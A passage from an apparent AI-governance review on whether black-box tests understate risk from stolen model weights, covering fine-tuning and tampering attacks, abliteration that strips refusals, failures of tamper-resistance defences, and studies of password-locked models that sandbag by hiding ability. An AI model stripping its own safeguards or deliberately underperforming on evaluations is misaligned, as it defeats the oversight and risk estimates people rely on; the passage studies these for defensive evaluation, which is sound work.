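On the original model, which had not undergone unlearning, the best prompt beat the best tampering method by four points. Such short fine-tuning can uncover knowledge a model already has but can add little, so we can't infer from this result what months of training would add.

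Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could predict how well untried prompt attacks would work. The gentler methods, such as deleting weights or fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia text, tended to work on the same models as the prompt attacks. Adding tampering results to a statistical forecast of the most successful prompt attack raised the correlation between forecast and outcome from 0.77 to 0.83. The correlations were weaker for private prompt attacks that AISI supplied and most of the team had never seen, but fine-tuning still matched or beat those attacks on 60 of the 65 model versions. A fine-tuning test therefore gives a cautious estimate of what jailbreaks might achieve, even for a model whose weights stay secure.

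Fine-tuning again tended to beat prompting when the comparison was repeated on nine versions of the same 8-billion-weight model, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests. That model is tiny by current standards, and other models may behave differently.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

If a model's biology score recovers after fine-tuning, the model may have kept the knowledge or quickly relearned it. Researchers can rule out relearning by using password-locked models, which they train to do badly unless the prompt contains a password. When a model does well with the password, testers know it has the ability, and they then try to bring it out without the password.

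Greenblatt and colleagues used such models in 2024 to stress-test elicitation. They trained the models on a small number of correct demonstrations, and *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes this as now the most widely adopted way to recover hidden ability.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models. Two hid ability on some tests, and three were harmless decoys with odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The other team had to identify the models that were hiding ability. After 160 hours of work, without being allowed to train the models, it classified one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three decoys. The hidden abilities were hard to spot from outside because the first team had trained its models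 to imitate a weaker model's answers.

The second team then got another 80 hours and was allowed to train the models on up to 16 correct answers. Training on a single correct answer restored the full performance of both models that were hiding ability. The team still classified only two of the five models correctly, because this training sometimes improved the decoys too. These errors hardly matter to a thief, who can use the restored ability without knowing whether the model had been hiding it.

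Training the models to stop refusing did not recover the hidden ability, and neither did training them on tasks where they were not underperforming. A helpful-only model could therefore comply with every request and still perform below its true level. Fine-tuning it on the task itself might close that gap.

Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that chooses to underperform. The method also requires a correct answer to show the model. Exam questions have known answers, but a state that wants help designing a new weapon may not have one.

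Besides fine-tuning a model, someone with the weights can change its activations while it runs. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that this recovered hidden ability about as well as fine-tuning on 11 password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights. On three locked models released by another team, it closed 99%, 94% and 44% of the performance gap. It also worked on writing code, where that team had found that only fine-tuning succeeded.

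### OpenAI's worst-case test

In all of these experiments, researchers suppressed an ability and then recovered it. A thief may also want to make the model more capable than it ever was. The best public evidence on that comes from OpenAI, which tried it on its open-weight model gpt-oss before releasing the model in August 2025.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who could not train a model like gpt-oss from scratch but had strong technical staff, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's own best training methods. First they trained the larger version of gpt-oss by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests, after which it refused almost none of them and kept its scores on general science questions. Then they trained it further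 to be as good as possible at dangerous biology, and separately at hacking.

The biology scores rose substantially on many tests. On a set of long-form questions about the stages of making a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. The retrained model remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though OpenAI had built training data for that skill. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology improvement to the removal of refusals and to a web browser, which the model learned to use better. Having several copies of the model answer and taking the most common answer did not improve the scores.

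After the team trained the model on 264 practice hacking challenges, its score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks that require a chain of steps, it solved nothing without hints, before or after training. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. It mostly failed because it worked poorly in general ways, such as wasting time or giving up on a promising approach, and OpenAI had already trained it extensively to work on its own. Other methods, including training it to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, added no more than four points.

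The retrained model was still weaker overall than o3, OpenAI's leading closed model at the time, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold in both fields. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On outside tests that OpenAI ran with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it was about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of the Chinese open model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. OpenAI released gpt-oss after concluding that it might add slightly to the biological risk from open models but did not advance the frontier.

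OpenAI wanted to release the model, so a reassuring result was convenient. But the study did not give rival open models the same treatment, which makes gpt-oss look worse by comparison. A more serious problem is that the training datasets were fairly small and the tools basic. The hacking data, for instance, contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might get further by putting back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

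There is also little published work to compare it with. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss is the only leading open-weight model whose developer has reported such fine-tuning tests before release.

### Removing refusals and adding ability

A thief can fine-tune a model to remove its refusals and add to its abilities, but the evidence for these two gains differs greatly.

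A thief can clearly remove a model's refusals. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the researcher Steph Guerra about her team's tests of several open models, calls removing their safeguards "pretty trivial and low-cost". People can do it without fine-tuning by editing the weights directly, a method known as abliteration. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* describes a test by Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, in which one small Llama model scored 97 out of 100 for refusing terrorist requests and an abliterated copy scored about 3. In September 2026, the model library Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 collections of files that their owners advertised as uncensored or free of safeguards.

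Newer models are harder to strip of their refusals in some cases but not others, depending on the model and the method. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared older and newer models in five pairs from four product lines, using 972 harmful requests. With the standard editing methods, the newer models kept between 1 point less and 37 points more of their refusals than the older ones. With a more flexible method, the range ran from 26 points less to 34 points more. These figures come from a fixed, modest search that a determined attacker could extend.

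But a model that complies with harmful requests may still not be capable enough to help much. The Tech Against Terrorism score measures whether a model provided what the user asked for, not whether anyone could act on it. Young cites an experiment in which removing refusals raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found in *TamperBench* that an attacker who removes refusals with only compliance in mind can even end up with a model that agrees to everything but has lost much of the ability that made it dangerous.

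The evidence that someone with the weights can add ability is much weaker. OpenAI tried hard and gained little in hacking. Most of its gains in biology came from removing refusals and adding a browser, and a tester could get the same gains by giving a helpful-only model a browser. Tampering with the unaltered Llama model added one point. In the auditing game, one worked example sometimes improved the harmless decoys' results, which is the clearest sign that ordinary tests miss something even when a model isn't hiding anything. A single example probably shows a model what kind of answer the test requires rather than teaching it the subject.

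The experiments so far support the view that weight access mostly releases ability already in the model. More effort could change this. None of the experiments gave a leading 2026 model to a large team with a year to work on it and secret data of its own, which is roughly what a state operation could supply. A thief may have little to add in hacking, because developers have strong commercial reasons to make their models as good as they can at programming. They have no such reason to train models for weapons work, so a state with its own laboratory records might add more there.

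### Training a model to resist tampering

Because refusals are so easy to remove, researchers have looked for ways to build protections that last after a model leaves the developer's control. Most of this work concerns openly released models, but the same protections would also be present in stolen weights.

Some defences try to make harmful fine-tuning ineffective, for instance by rehearsing attacks during training or by scrambling the model's internal handling of harmful topics. Others are meant to severely damage the model's general abilities if an attacker trains it to be harmful. Many of these defences looked strong in their inventors' own tests. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of fine-tuning, while outside teams usually break the best defences within several hundred steps.

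To compare defences on equal terms, Hossain and colleagues attacked 21 open models, including five defended versions of Llama 3, in nine ways, with 40 attempts to find good settings for each pair of model and attack. They scored the results with StrongREJECT, which rates from 0 to 1 how fully and convincingly a model answers harmful requests, and counted only attacks that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Every model, including the defended ones, scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

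Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, tested what happens if the attacker keeps fine-tuning. They applied six recent defences to four open models and fine-tuned each on 9,000 harmful examples at three speeds, for 3,375 steps. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start, by an average of 0.372 on the same 0-to-1 scale. On Llama 3.1 at the fastest setting, the defences made practically no difference, as the undefended model finished at 0.528 and the six defended ones between 0.515 and 0.527.

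There were exceptions. One defence, VAA, kept the harmfulness of a model named Zephyr below 0.07 throughout, but it also cut the model's general ability score before any attack from 0.664 to 0.425. On another model, VAA let harmfulness rise to 0.24 by the end, while general ability fell from 0.455 to 0.255. An attacker would have little use for such a model, so in that case the defence partly worked. Each run used a single random starting point and the models were small, so a result for one defence on one model could be luck, but the overall pattern is too consistent to be explained that way.

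Zloczower and colleagues explain this pattern convincingly. A developer has to choose a defence before the weights get out and can't adjust it afterwards, while the attacker sees the finished weights and decides how long to train. Each of the 15 defences they surveyed protects against an attacker of limited strength, such as one who changes the weights only slightly or trains for a few steps, but nothing stops a real attacker from exceeding that limit. They also cite Qi and colleagues, who overturned the published results for two defences, TAR and RepNoise, with changes as small as a different random seed or training schedule.

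An attacker can also avoid fine-tuning. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) points out that the designers of TAR and another defence, SEAM, assumed that attackers would have to fine-tune the model, and that nobody had tested either defence against abliteration. Young cites a test of fine-tuning defences on a Llama model in which abliteration succeeded 79 to 98% of the time, compared with 99% on the undefended model. His review also mentions training the model to answer most hazardous requests with falsified information instead of trying to preserve its refusals. That could waste a novice's time, though a state's specialists would be more likely to notice.

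### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

An attacker cannot uncover knowledge that a model never learned. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with documents related to biological threats removed. They used a list of suspect words to flag documents for removal, and in one version a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents. The strictest version removed 8 to 9% of documents, and filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed.

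The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology and no worse on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific papers, over about 10,000 steps. The models resisted this training, which was more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training had withstood. Fine-tuning on harmless text also failed to give the filtered models the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid those other defences.

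This is the best result in the field, but the attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that such an attack may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, even against models that hold out for thousands of steps. Tests this small do not show whether a defence would withstand an intelligence service.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information that the user supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models used it as effectively as the unfiltered ones. Adding a second defence, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful topics, prevented this. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and gave it the relevant documents. Such an attacker must already have the right documents, so the model may mainly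 save them time rather than provide information they lack. Training the filtered models on false biology as a further defence failed, and often left them with more knowledge of the subject than filtering alone did.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026) had more success with active suppression in *DETER*. They trained models with up to about a billion weights on text from which they had removed medical documents, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Every 50 steps, they inserted one step that pushed the model away from predicting the removed documents. They then measured how much medical text an attacker would need to make each model predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model does.

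| Defence, largest model | Medical text needed to undo it |
|---|---|
| Filtering alone | 0.10 million tokens |
| Filtering, then unlearning after training | 0.15 million tokens |
| Filtering with suppression during training | 2.09 million tokens |

Suppression made the attacker's work take about 20 times longer and did little damage to the model's general knowledge, though its knowledge of biology suffered somewhat. The increase was only 3 times in the smallest model and grew with model size, so it might be greater still in a large model. The attacker's work is still small in absolute terms, since 2.09 million tokens is roughly 0.01% of the approximately 21 billion on which the largest model was originally trained.

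Fine-tuning on 0.10 million tokens overcame filtering alone in Glarou and Jaggi's study, while 305 million tokens failed to do so in O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, but the two studies defined success differently. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether the model could answer questions about the subject. Glarou and Jaggi tested whether it could predict the text of medical papers, which may partly depend on picking up their vocabulary and style. A claim that filtering "resists fine-tuning" therefore means little unless it specifies what the attacker has to achieve.

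Filtering out only part of the biology text in a model's training data may have no effect on what the model can do. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. The two did about equally well on biology once both had stopped refusing.

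Filtering may also work less well in specialised models. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) tested filtering on models that work with proteins rather than ordinary language. The filtering removed the targeted ability and left others largely intact, but the protection did not necessarily last under fine-tuning. Developers have sometimes cited such filtering as a reason that releasing a model's weights is safe.

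Filtering training data is harder for hacking than for biology. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still sell a good assistant, but a model's hacking skill depends heavily on its general skill at programming and working through long tasks. Removing enough text to prevent the hacking skill would probably ruin the product.

For biology, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company that keeps its weights private could train the model without the dangerous material, store that material in a separate database, and let the model consult it only when working for trusted users. Someone who stole only the weights would get a model that lacks the knowledge. But an intruder who can reach the weights might also reach the database, and a state could assemble much of the material from published papers.

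## Do black-box tests understate risk when weights can be stolen?

Someone with a model's weights can get more out of it than a customer can, at least where training has suppressed an ability. Whether black-box tests therefore understate the risk depends on how likely theft is, what the thief could do without the model, and how long the stolen copy stays better than models anyone can download. These conditions considerably limit the case against black-box tests. Tests run with safeguards on can still understate the risk, but testing a helpful-only model largely addresses this problem.

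### The argument

*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines the assumptions behind any claim that a model is safe because it failed tests of dangerous abilities. One assumption is that the testers drew out as much ability as a malicious person could. For misuse, developers might be able to defend this assumption, but perhaps only if testers can do things the public cannot, such as fine-tune the model. As Barnett and Thiergart argued in their follow-up paper, theft of the weights removes that advantage.

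Testers with only black-box access never had it, so a thief starts ahead of them. The argument against relying on their results runs as follows:

1. A test result shows what people with a certain level of access, skill and budget got a model to do.
2. Someone with the weights can do everything that a person with black-box access can do, and for some abilities much more.
3. There is a real chance that some actor will steal the weights.
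4. That actor, or someone who gets the copy from it, could use the extra ability to cause harm that it could not have caused otherwise.
5. Therefore, a risk estimate that rests only on black-box results is too low.

The fine-tuning experiments support the claim about extra ability, and the companies' security supports the claim about theft. Most of the disagreement is about how much harm would be possible only with the stolen model.

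### Adding up the routes to a model

An actor might reach a model through an ordinary account, a fine-tuning service or theft. For each route r, let pᵣ be the chance that it gives the actor its best access during a year, and cᵣ the ability the actor can draw out that way. Let h(c) be the harm we would expect the actor to add with ability c, over and above what it would do without the model. The risk from that actor is the sum over all routes:

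R = Σ pᵣ × h(cᵣ)

Total risk is the sum over all actors, each with its own chances and its own h. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from a Washington think tank, similarly treats danger as how much closer a model moves a particular actor to a particular harm. The formula is a simplification, because an unmonitored thief can do more harm than a customer with the same ability.

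A black-box test with safeguards on measures c₁, the ability open to an ordinary customer, and so informs only one term. If a developer assumes that everyone else would also get only c₁ out of the model, its estimate is too low by

Σ pᵣ × [h(cᵣ) − h(c₁)]

This error is zero if nobody can get past ordinary access, or if the extra ability would make no difference to the harm.

A developer can also make the simpler mistake of ignoring theft when it estimates risk. Its test score may still be accurate. For example, models don't normally refuse to help with AI research, so an ordinary customer can see roughly how good a model is at it. The theft of such a model could do great damage, but the developer would need better security, not a better test, to reduce that risk.

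### A worked example

In this example with invented numbers, a developer scores a model out of 100 on biological weapons work and sets the capability threshold at 60.

| Access | Score |
|---|---|
| Black-box with safeguards | 10 |
| Safeguard-free | 50 |
| Fine-tuning | 65 |
| Weights | 70 |

A state has a 10% chance of stealing the weights each year, and nobody else gets beyond ordinary access. The state would add $2 billion of expected harm with a model above the threshold and none with a weaker one.

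If the developer tests only with safeguards on, it sees a score of 10 and puts the risk at zero, but the sum gives 10% of $2 billion, or $200 million a year. If the developer would accept a risk of up to $50 million, the verdict changes from safe to unsafe. Testing a helpful-only model would not have revealed the risk in this case, because its score of 50 is also below the threshold.

Small changes to the example can reverse this result:

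| Change | Yearly risk from theft | Does considering theft change the verdict? |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | Yes |
| Threshold at 80 | None | No, even the thief falls short |
| Threshold at 40 | $200 million | Yes, but a safeguard-free test would also have found the ability |
| Threshold at 5 | $200 million | No, the ordinary test already finds the ability |
| 2% yearly chance of theft | $40 million | No |
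| The state could do 90% of the harm without the model | $20 million | No |

With the threshold at 60, the verdict changes once the yearly chance of theft exceeds 2.5%. A policy that only compares a score with a threshold cannot account for the chance of theft. A developer that uses the score of 10 treats theft as impossible, and one that uses the score of 70 treats it as certain. Real harm also doesn't jump from nothing to $2 billion at a threshold, so an actual estimate would be less sensitive to the exact threshold than this one.

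### What would a state gain?

The most serious objection is in the last row of the table. A state that can break into a leading AI company has money, scientists and skilled hackers, so it may already be able to make a biological weapon if it wants one. Barnett and Thiergart concede that, as long as AI does not far exceed human ability, such actors may find it easier to pursue their goals directly than to spend heavily on getting dangerous help from a model.

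CSIS compares an actor's resources to a ladder that may or may not reach a gate, which represents a harmful outcome. States start with many of the rungs, and a model can add a few more. This supports the objection for a state that can already cause the harm. But a state that has laboratories and staff and lacks one kind of expertise may gain more from a model than a novice would, because the novice would still lack most of the other resources needed.

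Evidence from biology suggests that physical obstacles are a weaker reason to discount the risk from states than the risk from novices. According to CSIS, a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that AI models from mid-2025 had no significant effect on whether people completed a multi-stage task. In August 2026, by contrast, expert researchers used specialised models to design viruses that infect bacteria. They made and tested nearly 300 of the designs, and 16 worked. That project needed DNA synthesis, trained staff and extensive laboratory screening, all of which a state can supply. CSIS also cites an argument by David Allison and Stephen Herzog that AI could help states that already have nuclear scientists and industry, for instance with decisions about centrifuges.

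States probably have the most to gain in hacking and AI research. Hacking takes place entirely on computers, so a model can do nearly every step. Even a state with excellent hackers has a limited number of them, and Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model below human level could be worth the effort if it allowed attacks on an unprecedented scale. In a short blog post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee imagines a company whose unreleased model makes its AI research five times faster. A country that was behind could steal the model and speed up its own research by as much. Without such a speed-up, Banerjee thinks an unreleased model might not be worth stealing.

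A state that gains little from a stolen model could still pass it on. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could remove the safeguards and distribute the model on a large scale. Banerjee thinks a state would be unlikely to publish a stolen model, since this would reveal the theft and harm its diplomatic relations. The developer could recognise its own model by training it beforehand to respond in a particular way to a secret phrase. Selling the model to other states is more plausible, although buyers would pay less if free models were only a couple of months behind. A copy can also leak against the state's wishes, because the state has to guard the weights against thieves and its own disloyal staff.

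Even a small chance that the stolen copy becomes public can matter. In the worked example, suppose the state gains nothing from the model, but there is a 5% chance that its copy leaks. Many more people could then misuse the model, so assume a leak would cause $20 billion of expected harm. The yearly risk is 10% × 5% × $20 billion, or $100 million, twice what the developer accepts. If the chance of a leak is only 2%, the risk falls to $40 million and the model passes. Nobody has good evidence about the real chance of a leak, so the possibility of onward leaks weakens the objection but doesn't refute it.

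### Running the stolen copy

Anyone who steals a model's weights also needs computers to run them. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* describes what it takes to run Kimi K3, a large Chinese model with downloadable weights. The files take up about 1.56 terabytes. One widely used program for running models needs at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and a setup listed by Mozilla uses 64 or more chips. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guesses that the model is about as large as Claude Opus could plausibly be, and close to the smallest plausible size for Mythos. A stolen copy of a leading closed model would probably need at least similar equipment, which is out of reach for most amateurs but not for a state.

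Ord (2025) argues more generally in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that stolen weights become less valuable if developers improve their models mainly by using more computing power for each answer, rather than by spending much more on training. The thief avoids the cost of training but still has to pay for every answer. Running the model as widely as its developer does would cost the thief far more than the developer spent on training it.

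Many thieves would not need to use the model that widely. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. One long attempt with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 cost about $85 at list prices. Ten thousand attempts would cost $850,000, less than a tenth of the budget RAND assumes for an ordinary operation by a leading state. A real attack might cost more, because the simulated network had no active defenders and a thief might run the model less efficiently than Anthropic does, but a state could afford several times as much.

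Computing power is a tighter limit when the thief needs many copies at once, as in AI research. Ord cites Dario Amodei's estimate that the chips used to train a leading model can afterwards run millions of copies of it. A thief with a hundredth of the chips could run only about a hundredth as many. Chinese developers are already short of chips, according to Tom's Hardware's November 2026 report *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, and one of them, Zhipu AI, has reportedly postponed releases as a result. Such a company would have to take chips from its own models to run a stolen one. It might still do so if the stolen model sped up its research enough, but it would gain less than the original developer does.

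### How long does a stolen model stay ahead?

Theft adds little risk once anyone can download an equally capable model. How long that takes depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding the first publicly available closed model that reached an open model's score. AISI made a similar comparison for hacking, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives estimates for both hacking and general ability. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, some with public questions and some with private ones.

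| Estimate | Ability | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months; 6 for the best American model |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, public questions | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | General, private questions | 8–10 months |

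The longer lag on private questions suggests that open models' scores on well-known tests overstate their ability. If so, the shorter estimates understate what a thief would gain. Mowshowitz suspected that Kimi K3's scores were inflated in this way and guessed that it was about six months behind. Tom's Hardware reports that the lag could grow to nine months as chip restrictions and better defences against distillation slow Chinese developers.

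For hacking, the lag can be expressed as a difference in ability. The Decoder describes a Lyptus Research study that measured models by how long the tasks they can complete would take a person. Since 2024 that length has doubled about every 5.7 months, and open models trail by about the same amount of time. A thief would therefore get a model that can handle tasks roughly twice as long as the best open model can. The advantage is probably greater at times, because progress is uneven. AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability in April 2026, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and warned that its estimate could not predict whether open models would match them.

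A state that already has the best open-weight model would still gain something by stealing a better one. Uren (2026), who writes a security newsletter, argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made the debate over restricting Mythos moot, but CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found the open model GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. Open models are still certainly good enough to be dangerous. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before the fixes reached users, at a cost of about $1,000 each.

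The risk grows faster than the lag. Suppose again that the yearly chance of theft is 10%, spread evenly, and that open models match a new model four months after its developer finishes it. A thief's advantage then ranges from four months, if the theft happens on the first day, to almost nothing on the last. Averaged over all outcomes, including the likely one in which there is no theft, the advantage lasts about 2 days. With a lag of nine months, the average is about 10.5 days. The lag is a little over twice as long, but the average advantage is five times as long, because thieves have more time both to steal the model and to use it before open models catch up.

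Most of these lags are measured from the closed model's public release, and Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, a three-month lag becomes six months for someone who steals it at the start of internal use, and the exposure roughly quadruples. The published estimates do not directly measure the lag for a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company does not plan to release.

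This calculation suits harm that builds up over time, such as a hacking campaign. It works less well for a weapon design, which the thief keeps after the model is out of date, or for a lead in AI research, which may grow after open models have caught up with the stolen one.

A short lag reduces the risk that theft adds, but only because everyone else soon gets the same ability, so it doesn't make the world safe. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk from one release to the next can add up to a large one, even if each looks acceptable on its own.

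### A mistake that the developer cannot correct

Missing a dangerous ability in testing is a more serious mistake if the model is stolen. When a company discovers such an ability in a model it hosts, it can add a filter or withdraw the model the same day, but it can do neither to a stolen copy. Bengio and colleagues note that even when a developer has published weights deliberately, hosting sites can take down harmful versions, which puts off many casual users. A state that keeps its stolen copy secret doesn't depend on those sites.

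The thief can also use methods discovered after the developer ran its tests. Even with the same weights, a larger token budget alone can greatly improve performance. In the Lyptus study, according to The Decoder, GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks of about 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million. The risk from theft therefore depends on the best score anyone will get from the model while the stolen copy is still useful, which may be well above its score on the day of the test.

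However, better elicitation methods and larger budgets usually improve other models too. Once open models have caught up, the thief could apply the same methods to one of them and would gain little from the stolen copy. Later elicitation therefore adds most to the risk from theft in the first months, or when one developer is far ahead in a particular field.

### What is left of the argument

Black-box tests can understate the risk when weights can be stolen, but they don't always. The size of the error depends on how much more ability the thief can get out of the weights and how much more harm the thief could do with it, and usually these aren't both large. In biology, refusals and suppressed knowledge can hide much of a model's ability from a black-box test, but a state with a weapons programme may not need the help. In hacking, a state has much to gain, but OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss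 added little to what the model could already do.

If a company's security would not stop a particular actor from stealing the weights, the model's refusals are no evidence of what that actor could do with it. This applies to hacking as well as biology, because companies filter requests in both fields. Testing a helpful-only model removes most of this error. In models whose abilities nobody had deliberately suppressed, refusals account for most of the measured difference between black-box tests and tests with access to the weights.

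A helpful-only test may still miss the ability that a thief could add through fine-tuning and long effort. The argument gives a reason to worry about this added ability but no way to estimate it, and no published experiment comes close to the effort a state could make. The concern matters most when a score is just below the threshold, as in the worked example, where the score is 50 and the threshold is 60. A helpful-only score of 15 would be much more reassuring, unless the developer had trained the model to forget the subject, because tampering often reverses such training.

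## What access do evaluators assume and receive today?

Testing a helpful-only model removes most of the error that refusals cause, and leading developers already use such models for some of their own tests. They have published much less about what fine-tuning would add. Outside evaluators have usually had less access than company staff, and often only a few days to work. Since October 2026, some have worked inside the companies, mainly to study how models behave and how fast AI research is moving rather than what a thief could do with stolen weights.

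### The attacker that policies assume

For a time, Anthropic required its testers to "assume that jailbreaks and model weight theft are possibilities" (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2, 2025). They therefore had to test models without refusal training or anything else that could hide an ability. At minimum, they had to fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse as little as possible. They also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from scaffolds, further fine-tuning and expert prompting.

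According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), earlier versions called for using 1% of computing power for elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer. Anthropic dropped both figures in version 2.0 because specific methods went out of date and nobody could yet justify a precise buffer. From then on, testers were to match the effort they expected from attackers.

Under the 2025 rule, the assumed attacker may hold the weights but has modest means. Anthropic asked whether a model would stay below the thresholds unless there were surprising advances in "widely accessible" techniques. It defined these as techniques that a moderately resourced group could use without confidential information or large amounts of custom infrastructure. An intelligence service may have both, so a model could pass this test and still become dangerous in a state's hands. Anthropic also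 left some safety margin in case someone stole the model in the months after testing and improved it, but conceded that such gains were very hard to estimate.

Version 3.4 of the policy (July 2026) has no such rule. Anthropic promises to put significant effort into investigating the case for risk and to describe its evaluations in its Risk Reports, but it does not commit to a level of access or elicitation. The safety arguments that Anthropic recommends to all developers now cover theft of the weights. A developer can argue either that nobody is likely to steal the weights or that a thief could do little with them. Only the second argument requires a test with something like a thief's access.

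Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, testers try to get as much out of a model as the attacker in the relevant threat scenario could, using a version that almost never refuses and the best available scaffolds. They adjust their tests to the access they expect attackers to have, for instance by fine-tuning a model whose weights OpenAI plans to release. For a model that stays on OpenAI's servers, the assumed attacker is therefore a user who has got past the refusals rather than a thief who has the weights. Consistent with this, OpenAI ran its worst-case fine-tuning test on gpt-oss, which it was about to publish.

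Under the EU Code, companies should match the elicitation that realistic misusers could achieve, and the Code lists fine-tuning as one possible technique. Whether that covers someone with stolen weights depends on which misusers a company considers realistic. A company that considers only misuse by its customers could reasonably do much less than one that considers foreign intelligence services.

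### What developers test themselves

Anthropic seems to have kept using helpful-only models after dropping the rule on theft. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, which reports the model's test results, Anthropic describes testing a helpful-only version on influence campaigns. For malicious coding and computer use, it reports how often the released model refused, which measures a safeguard rather than an ability.

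Developers and their partners often switch safeguards off when they test hacking ability. Anthropic gives outside testers models with reduced safeguards, because the filters on its public models block work such as writing attack code and would distort the results. OpenAI's definition of a Critical hacking ability also concerns the model rather than the service around it, so a model that had the ability but always refused to use it would still qualify. The definition covers a model that can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra can find and exploit such flaws "with the right tools and access".

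For biology, companies combine benchmark scores with expert judgement. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, reports that experts generally thought Mythos 5.1 could do most steps of dangerous biological work, with narrow gaps. Some rated it a knowledgeable specialist, but none rated it a world-leading expert. It scored 77.6% on LatchBio, a test of biological data analysis, compared with 72.5% for the best earlier Claude model. On a hard set of protein problems, the score rose from 47.7% to 49.3%. These results apply to the model as Anthropic trained it, so they do not measure what a weapons programme would gain by training it further on the programme's own laboratory records.

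Google DeepMind's recent practice is harder to compare. Kumari, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, describes both automated tests and attempts by specialist teams to get past the safeguards. In its documents on the Gemini models, the company usefully reports content safety separately from advanced capabilities, but readers cannot tell from this whether the capability tests used a model without refusals.

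Companies have also begun to sell or lend models with weaker safeguards to selected customers. Anthropic does this with Mythos. *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the analyst firm Futurum, describes a Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, with looser limits on hacking for vetted defenders. A test without safeguards comes closer to the product these customers use. Futurum also warns that companies' published scores are hard to compare because they are based on different scaffolds, safeguards and amounts of reasoning.

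Critics who accuse developers of relying on black-box tests may mean that testers left the safeguards on, which is often untrue of the leading developers' own tests for dangerous abilities. Or they may mean that testers only sent text to the model and read its answers, which can be true even of a helpful-only test. But a developer's staff already have the weights and could fine-tune the model if the company decided the extra work was worthwhile, while outside testers usually can't fine-tune it.

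### Reporting results before and after safeguards

Even if a company tests a model without safeguards, outsiders may see only the results for the finished product. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) proposes that companies report results from both before and after safeguards are added. It defines a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses no request and is at least about as capable as the released version on harmless subjects. If no such model exists, the developer has to make a helpful-only version. The post-mitigation model has its refusal training and filters in place.

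Reporting both results distinguishes four situations:

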